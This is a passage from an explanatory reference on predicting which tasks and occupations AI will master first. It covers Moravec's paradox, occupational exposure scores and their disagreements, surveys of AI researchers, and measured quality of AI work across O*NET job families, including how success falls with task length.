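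His last point is that "hard" can stop being true very quickly, and his example is computer vision.

### The 2012 advance in computer vision

For decades people cited vision as a prime example of the paradox, because a toddler can tell a cat from a dog and computers could not do it reliably. Then, in the 2012 ImageNet competition, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton failed to identify the main object in 15.3% of photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next-best team. Programs had five guesses per photograph, and the objects came from 1,000 categories.

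The network had learned from about 1.2 million labeled photographs, using graphics processors, chips designed for video games that also suit this kind of arithmetic. Narayanan points out that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec's book appeared. Vision was as old and as heavily optimized by evolution in 2012 as in 1988, so the difference came from more data and computing power.

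He concludes that expecting robotics to stay hard would be false comfort, and that the same kind of breakthrough could well happen there. Moravec's claim is a poor guide to how long a hard task will stay hard, but a better guide to which tasks AI masters first. Computers beat the world champion at chess in 1997 and became good at recognizing objects 15 years later, which is the order Moravec predicted.

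### Which of Erdil's premises survive?

Narayanan doesn't dispute the argument from the size of the genome, which still holds. The estimate of lifetime computation spans a factor of 100, but a rough figure is enough for the argument.

The weak point is the claim that AI already has more data than the brain. This is clearly true of text but not of handling objects, because nobody has recorded a lifetime of hands at work in a form that robots can learn from. If robots have seen far less than a five-year-old has, they could be clumsy even with algorithms as good as the brain's. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a company that trains AI models for robots, attributes the paradox to scarce data. In its tests, a model pretrained on many robot tasks succeeded in 52% of attempts at household chores on average, while a model without that pretraining never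 succeeded.

Language poses a related problem for the evolutionary explanation. Children learn to speak from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs, so the brain's algorithm for learning language must be much more efficient. AI still mastered language early because there was enough text to make up for the difference. The brain's advantage therefore seems to delay AI mainly where data is scarce. This fits Erdil's full rule, which includes data, but it means that evolution explains less.

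The evidence since 2025 is also mixed on whether AI masters evolutionarily old skills last. Running is one of the oldest and most useful animal abilities, yet in August 2026 a humanoid robot ran 100 meters in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, considers it easier to send people to the Moon than to build a humanoid that reliably loads a dishwasher. A running track is predictable, whereas a robot loading a dishwasher has to notice and recover when plates slip or cutlery gets in the way.

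The old claim is too broad for perception and movement as a whole, but Moravec and Erdil have been right so far about dexterity in places that nobody has arranged for a machine. Scarce data would also explain why machines have been slow to master this kind of dexterity, and the two explanations have rarely led to different predictions so far.

### Two claims under one name

People use "Moravec's paradox" to mean either that physical work is hard for AI, or that what people find easy is hard for AI and what they find hard is easy for it. Narayanan's table seriously weakens the second claim but affects the first much less, because the first compares work such as plumbing and bookkeeping regardless of how hard people find it. Stock-market prediction and deciphering lost scripts also matter less here, because a forecast about jobs covers only tasks that people already get paid to do.

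*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) comes closest to the test Narayanan asks for, and it covers only computer work, so it doesn't test physical skill. It had AI agents attempt 108 long tasks in ordinary software, such as filing an expense claim from scattered receipts. It rated a task easy for people if a skilled user needed less than 30 minutes and hard if they needed more than two hours. For AI, it averaged the partial scores of five models and rated a task easy if the average was above 0.7 and hard if it was below 0.3.

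| Difficulty for people | Hard for AI | Easy for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hard (over 2 hours) | 76.3% | not reported |
| Medium | 57.4% | not reported |
| Easy (under 30 minutes) | 44.4% | 11.1% |

The tasks that were hard for people were also the hardest for AI models, so human and machine difficulty are not opposites. But only about one in nine of the tasks that were easy for people was also easy for the models. One task included a moving pop-up window that a person would close without thinking, but by the time the model had looked at a screenshot and decided where to click, the close button was somewhere else.

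The easy group is small, since about 70% of the tasks take people more than an hour. Time is also only one measure of difficulty, and the results cover only models from mid-2026. Even so, this is better evidence than a list of striking examples. It supports Erdil's view that human and machine difficulty are related, but that evolution obscures the connection.

Other benchmarks include tasks that involve no physical work and are easy for people, but that AI fails. People could solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no instructions, while the leading AI systems of March 2026 scored below 1% (Chollet, 2026). In January, *BabyVision* (2026) reported that models were consistently weak at basic visual tasks that children aged 3 to 12 can do and that go beyond object recognition, such as tracking a line or telling similar shapes apart. *KidVis* (2026) tested 20 models against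 six- and seven-year-olds and linked the models' failures to Moravec's paradox.

These results show that such tasks exist but can't show how common they are, because the designers looked for tasks that people do easily and machines do badly. Every task therefore came from one cell of Narayanan's table.

People also tend to extend the paradox to new skills. A later Epoch AI podcast with Erdil as a guest applies it to agency and common sense, which were still difficult for AI despite its gains in reasoning. These skills may well be old in evolutionary terms, but if people add each AI weakness to the list only after discovering it, the paradox can't be wrong and predicts nothing. The narrow version about physical work is safer for forecasting, since anyone can rate a task's physical demands in advance.

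### Schaal's index

Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to turn Erdil's argument into a forecast for the whole US labor market. Schaal had three language models (o4-mini, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) score about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on each of four factors, from 0 to 2, with 2 being the most automatable.

| Factor | A task scores 2 if |
|---|---|
| Performance variance (PV) | Trained workers differ widely in how well they do it |
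| Tacit knowledge (TK) | It needs little know-how that is hard to put into words |
| Data abundance (DA) | Many digital examples exist |
| Algorithmic efficiency gap (AG) | The human brain has little advantage, as in purely digital work |

An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with all four factors counting equally:

$$E_j = \frac{\sum_i w_i \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}\,(PV_i + TK_i + DA_i + AG_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

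The weight *w* is 2 for a core task and 1 for a supplemental one. In a hypothetical occupation with two tasks, the core task scores 2, 1, 2 and 2, an average of 1.75, and the supplemental task scores 0, 1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.25. The occupation's score is (2 × 1.75 + 0.25) / 3 = 1.25.

Online merchants, logistics analysts, graphic designers, market research analysts and pharmacy technicians ranked as the most automatable. Riggers, power-line installers, quarry rock splitters, furnace lining repairers and oil-field laborers ranked as the least. Among broad groups, management, technical and scientific jobs scored highest, and maintenance, agriculture and construction scored lowest. This ranking is close to Erdil's list.

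Schaal's main evidence for the index is a correlation of 0.72 with the exposure score of Eloundou and colleagues, who asked instead how much time a language model could save. The correlation shows that the results don't depend much on the wording of the question. But in both cases the raters gave their impressions of the same O\*NET descriptions, and raters can agree and all be wrong. To show that AI advances in the order the index predicts, Schaal would have to compare the scores with what AI went on to do.

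The match with Erdil's list is even weaker evidence, because the instructions to the models include the theory that high variance suggests evolution hasn't optimized a task, so the task may be easier to systematize. They also give repairing household plumbing as an example of a 0 on the algorithmic gap and writing software documentation as an example of a 2. Given these examples, a high ranking for plumbers would have been surprising. Schaal acknowledges that the examples may have anchored the models, but he thinks the match goes beyond them.

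Among the raters, o4-mini and Claude agreed closely (a correlation of 0.81), but Gemini agreed less with both (0.60 and 0.71) and scored only about 60% of the tasks successfully. Gemini also rated almost any occupation with "technician" in its name as highly automatable, and Schaal warns that pharmacy technicians may rank high because of this error. He describes the link between tacit knowledge and wages as positive in some places and negative in others, perhaps because a high score on the tacit knowledge factor means little tacit knowledge, so that finding is best ignored.

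The scores are still useful for checking against AI progress in 2026 and later, because Schaal published them in October 2025 and asked for ratings of what each task fundamentally requires rather than what AI could do at the time.

### Ratings of the ten test tasks

The ratings are this reference's own. The sensorimotor column uses the definition in the first section, and low demand predicts early mastery. The variance column uses Erdil's rule, which compares median practitioners with the best ones who have the same training. A wide gap between them predicts early mastery.

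| Task | Sensorimotor demand | Gap between median and best | Reason for the gap rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing a payroll | Low | Narrow | Trained clerks nearly all get it right |
| Writing a program that must pass tests | Low | Wide | Erdil calls the difference between programmers substantial |
| Reading a chest X-ray | Medium | Medium | Most radiologists agree on clear films and differ on subtle ones |
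| Diagnosing from a case | Low | Wide | A few doctors solve puzzling cases that most miss |
| Removing a gallbladder | High | Medium | Routine operations mostly go well, but skill shows in difficult ones |
| Finding the legal authorities on a point | Low | Medium | Most lawyers find the main cases, and the best find the obscure ones |
| Drafting a brief | Low | Wide | Leading advocates write far better briefs than the average lawyer |
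| Driving a taxi | Medium | Narrow | Experienced drivers differ little on an ordinary trip |
| Diagnosing a boiler fault from a description | Low | Medium | The best technicians need fewer clues |
| Wiring a new house | High | Narrow | Qualified electricians reach much the same result |

The sensorimotor rating for reading X-rays is the most debatable. The task requires perception but no movement, and the radiologist looks at a finished image rather than at the world, so a stricter interpretation of the definition would make the rating low. Going by what Moravec wrote in 1988, a rater at the time might have made it high.

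Ranking the tasks by sensorimotor demand predicts that AI will master six of them first, all tied, then X-rays and driving, and finally gallbladder surgery and wiring. Because of the ties, the rank correlation with any untied order of mastery cannot exceed about 0.88. The sensorimotor ratings correlate at 0.61 with the ratings for data availability, but only at 0.20 with routineness and 0.10 with verifiability. Physical work tends to leave few records, so these ten tasks provide little evidence about whether robots lack good algorithms or good data.

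The variance rule ranks programming, diagnosis and briefs first, then X-rays, surgery, legal research and boiler faults, and payroll, driving and wiring last. Because tasks within each group are tied, the rule's rank correlation with an untied ranking can't exceed about 0.94. Its correlation with the routineness ratings is −0.57. The two disagree most about payroll, which is first by routineness and tied for last by variance, although software has been calculating wages for decades.

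## Occupational exposure scores and expert forecasts

The four features predict which tasks AI will master first, but workers and governments mostly want to know about jobs. Since 2013, economists have turned task features into scores for whole occupations, usually by rating the tasks or abilities that O\*NET lists for a job and averaging the ratings. The best-known scores disagree about lawyers, doctors and plumbers, and only some roughly match what people now use AI for.

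### Bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, argued that the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks no longer described what computers could do, since Google already had self-driving cars. They instead identified three kinds of problems engineers had not yet solved: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, and social intelligence. A job that needs a lot of any of these should resist automation.

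With a group of AI researchers, they first labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then picked nine O\*NET ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, to represent the bottlenecks. Finally, they trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from the ratings and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. Occupations above 70% held about 47% of US workers.

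Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers, tax preparers, insurance underwriters, library technicians and data entry keyers a 99% probability of computerisation, and recreational therapists the lowest, at 0.3%. They also forecast that machines would soon take over legal writing and truck driving but not persuasion, all three of which the 2003 grid had classed as non-routine.

The method extends the opinions behind 70 labels to the other 632 occupations, so its estimates can't be better than those opinions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the classifier's accuracy is unknown and that some of its results are surprising, such as the high probabilities of automation for cooks and waiters.

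In 2018 Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock scored tasks instead of whole occupations. They had online crowdworkers apply the 2017 rubric, which covers criteria such as digital data, clear goals and quick feedback, to the work activities in O\*NET. Each occupation received a "suitability for machine learning" score from 1 to 5. Concierges and mechanical drafters scored highest, at 3.90, and massage therapists lowest, at about 2.8. Most occupations fell in a narrow range between these scores, and the averages for broad groups were nearly equal. Almost every job has some suitable tasks by this measure, so the score is a weak guide to which jobs AI would change first.

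### Patents and abilities

Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, used patents rather than people's opinions. He selected AI patents by keywords such as "neural network" and used software to extract each verb and its object from the titles, so "Method for diagnosing diseases" becomes the pair (diagnose, disease). He did the same with O\*NET tasks, so a doctor's task of interpreting tests to diagnose a patient's condition becomes (interpret, test) and (diagnose, condition). If pairs similar to (diagnose, condition) make up 0.1% of all the pairs in AI patent titles, that pair scores 0.001. The doctor's score is the average of the scores for all their pairs, weighted by the importance of each task.

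Physicists, astronomers, marine engineers and water treatment operators ranked highest for exposure to AI, while work that depends on strong interpersonal skills scored low. Webb also scored robots and ordinary software, and found that robots mostly affected low-wage jobs, software middle-wage jobs and AI high-wage jobs. The method is easy to inspect, but a patent title describes what an inventor wants a machine to do, which may differ greatly from what it does well.

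Webb also set out three features that should decide which tasks AI can learn: the data available, how easily the result can be measured (close to verifiability), and the actions a program can take in the world, which he called "levers". He expected dexterous manipulation to suit reinforcement learning better than public relations, because engineers can simulate a robot more easily than a person. Four years later, public relations specialists had one of the highest scores on the best-known measure of exposure to language models. Those models had learned from text and did not need simulated people.

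Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans scored occupations by the abilities they require. Online workers judged how closely each human ability in O\*NET, from oral comprehension to arm-hand steadiness, related to areas in which researchers were tracking AI progress, such as image recognition and language modeling. An occupation's score is the average for its abilities, weighted by how much the job needs each one. Genetic counselors, financial examiners and actuaries scored highest, and dancers lowest. The score relies on a loose match between AI areas and human abilities. For example, a program that recognizes speech well may lack the oral comprehension a counselor needs.

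### The beta score

The score that most later research uses comes from Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, who released it in 2023. They introduced the usual test of exposure, whether AI could halve a task's time at equal quality, and had both people and GPT-4 apply it. Each task gets one of these labels:

- E0: no, or not by half.
- E1: yes, with the language model alone.
- E2: yes, but only with extra software built around the model.

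A further label, E3, covers tasks that also need the model to understand images, and it counts the same as E2.

We can label one task by hand. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) splits the O\*NET task of preparing a tax return into the steps below. The minutes for each step are invented.

| Step | Minutes now | With a chatbot alone | With AI built into tax software |
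|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering and reviewing documents | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| Computing taxable income | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Entering the data | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Reviewing the return | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Talking to the client | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Authorizing the return | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 120 | 90 | 55 |

The chatbot alone leaves 90 minutes of work, more than half, so the task isn't E1. The built-in version leaves 55, so the task is E2. An occupation's beta score gives full credit for E1 tasks and half credit for the rest:

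$$\beta = s_{E1} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{E2} + s_{E3})$$

where each *s* is the share of the occupation's tasks with that label, counting core tasks more heavily than supplemental ones. If three tasks in ten are E1, four are E2 and three are E0, and all ten are core, beta is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Survey researchers (0.84), interpreters and translators (0.82), public relations specialists (0.81) and writers (0.79) had the highest exposure scores. Thirty-four occupations, including stonemasons, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics, had no exposed tasks. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports average scores for broad occupational groups, from 0.069 in construction and extraction to 0.741 in computer and mathematical work. Eloundou and colleagues concluded that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% at least half.

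The half credit has no empirical basis, and the results depend heavily on it. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the 2023 scores with different amounts of credit for tasks that need extra software or vision. With no credit, 5.5 million US workers are in occupations that score above 0.5. With half credit the number is 36.2 million, and with full credit it is 74.1 million.

### Five occupations compared

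The table compares the 2013 probabilities with the 2023 beta scores and with the index that Mouchel and colleagues calculated in 2026. Where the exact occupation has no score, the table gives the score for the closest occupation that has one.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Beta, 2023 | Mouchel and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 94% | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Lawyers | 3.5% | 0.49 (all legal work) | 0.60 (all legal work) |
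| Physicians | 0.4% | 0.48 (general pediatricians) | 0.05 (general pediatricians) |
| Electricians | 15% | 0.07 (all construction work) | Lower still |
| Plumbers | 35% | 0.07 (all construction work) | Lower still |

The rank correlation between the first two columns of scores is only 0.15. In 2013, plumbers were rated ten times as likely to be automated as lawyers, but by 2023 legal work scored seven times as high as construction.

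Pediatricians' exposure score fell between 2023 and 2026, although AI got better at diagnosis. The 2023 ratings gave partial credit for a lot of work that better software might speed up. In 2026, Mouchel and colleagues told their raters to label each task by the part that takes the most time, and pediatricians spend much of their time seeing children in person. AI already matches doctors at diagnosing from a written case, but neither score could be used to predict when that would happen, because both are averages over a whole job.

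Averaging also hides differences between the ten test tasks. If we give each task the 2013 probability of the occupation that usually does it, payroll comes first (97%), then finding legal authorities (94%, for paralegals), driving a taxi (89%), diagnosing a boiler fault (65%, for heating mechanics), programming (48%), wiring (15%) and drafting a brief (3.5%). Reading X-rays, diagnosing from a case and removing a gallbladder tie for last because physicians and surgeons, who do all three, form one category. These forecasts, published years before most of the outcomes, rank diagnosing boiler faults ahead of programming and give no reason to expect AI to read X-rays before it performs surgery.

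### Why older and newer scores disagree

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues matched the scores to the same list of occupations and compared them with wages.

| Score | Correlation with wages |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | −0.07 |
| Webb | 0.27 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | 0.54 |
| Eloundou and colleagues | 0.42 |

Frey and Osborne found the most exposure in low-wage jobs, while Felten and Eloundou found it in high-wage jobs, partly because the technology had changed. In 2013, Frey and Osborne listed three bottlenecks to automation: creativity, social intelligence, and perception and manipulation. The first two are most common in well-paid work, and language models have since learned to write, draw and hold a conversation. Without those two bottlenecks, only perception and manipulation remain, and most of the jobs that need them are manual.

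Language models can't be the whole explanation, though, because Webb and Felten found more exposure in high-wage jobs before ChatGPT existed. The scores also measure different things. Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could take over a whole occupation within a few decades. Webb and Felten measured how much a job overlaps with what AI researchers are working on, and Eloundou asked whether existing tools could halve the time a task takes. An actuary's work may overlap heavily with AI research even if the actuary is hard to replace.

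*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Frank and colleagues (2025) that compared a decade of exposure scores. The scores correlated weakly with one another, and some correlated negatively. No single score predicted unemployment risk well, but a weighted combination of several explained 29.8% of the variation between occupations. The combination did better because the scores measure different things. It is useful for studying unemployment, but it doesn't show which score accurately measures what AI can do.

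### Do the scores match what people use AI for?

Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic compared beta ratings with Claude use and found that 97% of the use fell on tasks that raters had judged feasible (a beta of 0.5 or 1), and 68% on tasks with a beta of 1. This is better than chance, since raters judged only about 55% of all tasks feasible.

But beta is poor at predicting which office tasks people bring to Claude, though it does well at setting aside work such as dishwashing. Mouchel and colleagues measured this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen task with recorded use scores higher than one without. Random guessing would get 0.5. Beta gets 0.766 across all tasks but only 0.543 among those rated feasible.

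A simpler description of a job may be nearly as informative as its exposure score. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026), O\*NET's ratings of ten basic skills explain about 72% of the variation in exposure between occupations, with the strongest links to writing, reading, critical thinking and speaking. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre et al., 2026) averages exposure scores over the workforces of 141 countries and finds that the averages predict how much each country uses AI. But the share of white-collar workers alone explains 91% of the variation in exposure between countries. Rich countries also have more office workers and better access to AI, so the correlation between exposure and AI use is weak evidence that the scores are accurate in detail.

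Massenkoff and McCrory built their own measure, which counts a task as covered if people use Claude for it enough at work and its beta is at least 0.5. The second condition builds in some agreement with beta. Tasks that people hand over completely get full weight, and tasks where Claude only assists get half. Computer programmers have 75% coverage and data entry keyers 67%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, have none. The same measure gave the 33% coverage of computer and mathematical work, against 94% rated feasible.

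### Why use is an imperfect measure of mastery

Claude's users are not a representative sample of workers. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) report that computer and mathematical occupations hold only 3.4% of US jobs but account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its business use. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and account for 0.7% of conversations. When Yin and Ogut used these records to estimate AI's effect on employment, switching from consumer to business conversations reversed the sign of the result. Weighting occupations by their actual share of the workforce shrank the estimates by 42% to 93%.

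Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a nationally representative sample of US workers which tasks they used AI for, and found that exposure scores only partly explained the answers. Dominski and colleagues produced scores that more closely matched adoption rates from the same survey project. They had three AI models rate 99,157 small steps of work against four stages of AI, from the machine learning that preceded ChatGPT to today's agents. Workers in occupations whose scores rose most between the first stage and the last tended to report the most AI use. But the models were built after most of these stages, so their ratings may reflect knowledge of what happened.

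Even a perfect record of use wouldn't measure mastery. Chat records look much the same whether someone rewrites most of Claude's draft or sends it unchanged. Many machines that do a whole task, such as payroll software and driverless taxis, leave no trace in chat records. People also use AI for small parts of tasks that it can't do as a whole. Mouchel and colleagues' index rated 23.6% of the tasks with recorded Claude use in their sample as not exposed, mostly because AI helped with paperwork in a job that was mainly something else.

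### Unstable raters

Most recent scores come from AI models, and they vary widely by model. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three newer models repeat the 2023 rating with the same instructions and tasks. Agreement on the labels was as low as 57%, and average exposure differed 3.6-fold. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the share of an average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%. One model rated 3% of occupations as high-risk, and another rated 51% as high-risk. Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less exposed.

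Lund and colleagues report that in this experiment the models gave stable ratings to purely physical and purely linguistic work, and disagreed most about supervisors and jobs that mix thinking with manual work. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found something similar with the RL Feasibility Index. Pairs of models agreed on whether a task needs a body for about 94% to 95% of tasks, but one model gave the remaining tasks an average score of 59.6 and the other two gave them about 52. So two raters may produce similar rankings and still disagree about how many jobs are at risk. According to Northwestern's account, however, Yin and her colleagues found that even the rankings barely correlated.

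For testing a predicted order, differences in level are harmless if every occupation shifts by the same amount. Differences in ranking are not.

In November 2026, Mouchel and colleagues compared exposure scores from seven open models with recorded Claude use. Six of the models had average scores between 0.288 and 0.369, and the seventh, Qwen3, averaged 0.205. The seven models' combined scores ranked tasks better than the 2023 ratings did. Among tasks rated feasible, the AUC rose from 0.543 to between 0.642 and 0.670, a real improvement, though the ranking is still far from accurate. When the researchers weighted the models by how well they fitted Claude use, Qwen3 received half the weight. Few tasks had any recorded use, so this favored Qwen3, which answered "not exposed" most often.

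### Scoring from evidence

When a model rates a task from its name alone, the rating reflects what the model's training text suggests about AI, which may be out of date or just fashionable. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, May 2026) proposes requiring raters to cite evidence. Its system finds news reports and research abstracts relevant to each task, adds O\*NET's description of the working conditions, and has an open model label the task and give reasons. Anyone can read the reasons and repeat the rating when AI improves.

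Changing only the setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words changed the label for more than 20% of tasks when the model had no evidence, but for fewer than 1.6% when it did. Where the two methods disagreed, human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based label more than 72% of the time.

Stable labels can still be wrong, and models given the same articles will tend to agree. In the team's November study, adding evidence and working conditions mainly lowered the scores and made them slightly worse at ranking individual tasks by use. For whole occupations, however, the correlation rose from 0.602 to 0.662 when all seven models were weighted equally. News reports are also weak evidence, because companies announce successes more readily than failures. Still, the proposal makes it easier to see why a task got its score.

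### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, has surveyed AI researchers to get the dates that exposure scores lack. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 352 researchers in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI conferences. For each task on a list, respondents estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do it, whether or not anyone used AI for that task.

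The answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. In 2016 the researchers gave even odds that machines would beat people at every task within 45 years and be able to take over every job within about 120 years. If a job is a bundle of tasks, the two dates should be close. The 2023 survey had a similar gap, with 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all jobs. Its date for all tasks was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's.

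The order of the forecasts might still be right even if the dates are not. The table lists six tasks from the 2016 survey.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots still fold mixed clothes badly |
| Translating languages | 2024 | Done for languages with plenty of text |
| Writing a high-school essay | 2026 | Done |
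| Driving a truck | 2027 | Driverless trucks on some routes; people drive the rest |
| Working as a surgeon | 2053 | Not done |
| Proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals | About 2060 | AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis |

Ranking translation, essays and mathematics as tied for first, trucks next, and laundry and surgery as tied for last gives a rank correlation of −0.15 with the forecast order. Counting mathematics as done is generous, because the question was about machines that prove such theorems routinely and on their own, and a mathematician worked with Claude on the Riemann hypothesis. These six tasks were also deliberately selected from a list of more than 30.

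The two large errors were in opposite directions. The researchers expected laundry folding decades too early relative to mathematics, which is the mistake Moravec warned about. The other tasks have followed the predicted order, with translation and essays first and trucks next, while AI has yet to master surgery. The researchers expected some physical work to be hard, since they put surgery near the end, but they may have treated folding as a simple, repetitive job, as most people do.

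The 2023 survey added two tasks that illustrate the same point more clearly. One was installing the electrical wiring in a new home, and the other was solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. The researchers put both among the later tasks on the list. Within three years AI had produced solutions to two of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, but no machine wires new houses.

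## Measured quality of AI work across occupations

Since 2025, several teams have gone beyond exposure scores and surveys by giving AI systems tasks from many occupations and having people from those occupations judge the results. All of them left out physical work, so their results provide a good deal of evidence about routineness, data availability and verifiability but very little about sensorimotor demand.

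### Sixty thousand ratings of written work

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the broadest of these tests, with 60,845 ratings of AI answers to 6,648 O\*NET tasks. The researchers first used GPT-4 to remove every task on which a language model would save less than 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of each remaining task, matched to the occupation's usual level of education and training. For each example, five models from a pool of 41, released between June 2023 and August 2025, wrote answers of no more than 700 words.

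The raters were US workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation, and the team did not tell them that AI had written the answers. They scored each answer from 1 to 9 as a manager would judge it. A score of 7 means the manager could use the answer as it stands, 8 means it matches an average worker's, and 9 means it is better than that. This is close to the level 2 standard, though the raters applied it to invented examples rather than their own firm's work.

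Across all models, 60.0% of answers scored at least 7, 49.7% at least 8, and 27.0% scored 9. The table gives the share scoring at least 7 in each of O\*NET's job families.

| Job family | Ratings | Usable without edits | Average human time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 920 | 69.0% | 5.1 |
| Construction and extraction | 665 | 68.4% | 12.1 |
| Healthcare support | 1,060 | 68.0% | 1.3 |
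| Farming, fishing and forestry | 175 | 68.0% | 4.5 |
| Production | 1,425 | 67.9% | 3.3 |
| Building and grounds cleaning | 355 | 66.8% | 6.6 |
| Transportation and material moving | 1,110 | 66.0% | 1.4 |
| Personal care and service | 1,770 | 65.5% | 2.9 |
| Protective service | 925 | 64.9% | 5.8 |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 5,235 | 64.9% | 3.8 |
| Food preparation and serving | 1,275 | 64.8% | 2.4 |
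| Office and administrative support | 5,680 | 63.9% | 3.2 |
| Sales | 2,965 | 62.6% | 4.8 |
| Community and social service | 2,015 | 61.5% | 11.2 |
| Education and library | 6,050 | 61.0% | 7.5 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 3,955 | 57.4% | 14.1 |
| Management | 6,510 | 56.0% | 16.8 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5,755 | 55.6% | 20.2 |
| Business and financial operations | 5,925 | 55.6% | 13.7 |
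| Architecture and engineering | 2,725 | 55.1% | 21.3 |
| Life, physical and social science | 3,750 | 54.8% | 16.3 |
| Legal | 600 | 49.8% | 10.1 |

### Why repair work comes out on top

This is nearly the reverse of the exposure ranking, where computer work scores highest and construction lowest. The difference comes from how the tasks were selected. GPT-4 had already removed most physical work, and GPT-5 kept only examples that a written answer could complete. A mechanic's remaining tasks are paperwork, such as a maintenance plan or a note to a customer. The table therefore shows that the written tasks in manual occupations are easy for AI, but it contains no evidence about physical tasks such as fixing an engine.

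The examples also vary in difficulty because each asks for what someone in the occupation can write, such as an experienced roofer or a lawyer. Legal work may rank last because its examples are harder, or because lawyers are stricter readers. The legal figure could also be off by several points, since 600 ratings at five per example cover only about 120 examples.

None of the predictors explains the table well. Office support, the most rule-bound of the desk jobs, beats management by only 8 points. Computer and mathematical work, where much of the work can be checked automatically, is near the bottom. Task length explains part of this, because these tasks take people much longer than office tasks, and the overall relationship between length and success would account for about five of the eight points between the two families. The models also had to answer in text and could not run code, so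 they could not use the tests that make programming easy to check. Data availability is no better a predictor, since courts publish an enormous amount of legal text and legal work still comes last.

### Task length and METR's time horizons

Families with shorter tasks tend to score higher (the rank correlation is about 0.65), but length explains little within a family. Mertens and colleagues fitted one curve to all the ratings:

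$$P(\text{usable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1.02\,-\,0.27\log_{10}T)}}$$

*T* is the number of minutes the task takes a person. The formula gives about 68% for a 10-minute task, 62% for a 100-minute task and 55% for a 1,000-minute task (about two working days).

METR had found that success falls much more steeply with task length on software and research tasks, with a slope of −1.08 instead of −0.27. METR summarizes a model by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The difference in slope matters a lot for anyone using a time horizon as a forecast. The table compares the MIT curve with a steeper one that passes through the same point at 60%.

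| Required success rate | Longest task, slope −0.27 | Longest task, slope −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 minutes | 1¼ hours |
| 60% | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 50% | 100 hours | 7½ hours |

A model can reasonably be said to handle tasks of a few hours if the curve is steep. With the shallow curve, the length of task it can handle ranges from four minutes to more than two working weeks depending on the required success rate, so a single horizon is almost uninformative.

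The shallow slope also makes progress look faster when it is measured in task length. Among the best models of each period, the task length at any fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months. With METR's steeper slope, the same yearly improvement would have doubled it about every nine and a half months. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to quote success rates.

They tested several explanations for the gap between the two slopes. Dropping METR's shortest tasks only changes its slope from −1.08 to −0.99. Errors in the raters' estimates of task length would flatten the MIT curve, but the typical estimate would have to be off by a factor of 5.5 to explain the gap. Fitting each model separately doesn't bring the slopes together either. They find it most promising that METR's tasks, such as finding a subtle bug or implementing a known algorithm, are more deterministic, while most office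 work has many acceptable answers.

Their theoretical model shows how this could work. Suppose a task of length *T* needs a number of critical steps that grows as *T* to the power γ, and a model fails at the first fatal mistake. If the logarithm of the number of steps a model survives follows a logistic distribution with spread σ, then the slope of the curve is

$$\beta = -\frac{\gamma}{\sigma}$$

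When each step depends on the one before, as in a long program, γ is large and success falls quickly with length. A weak paragraph need not ruin the rest of a written task whose parts are only loosely connected.

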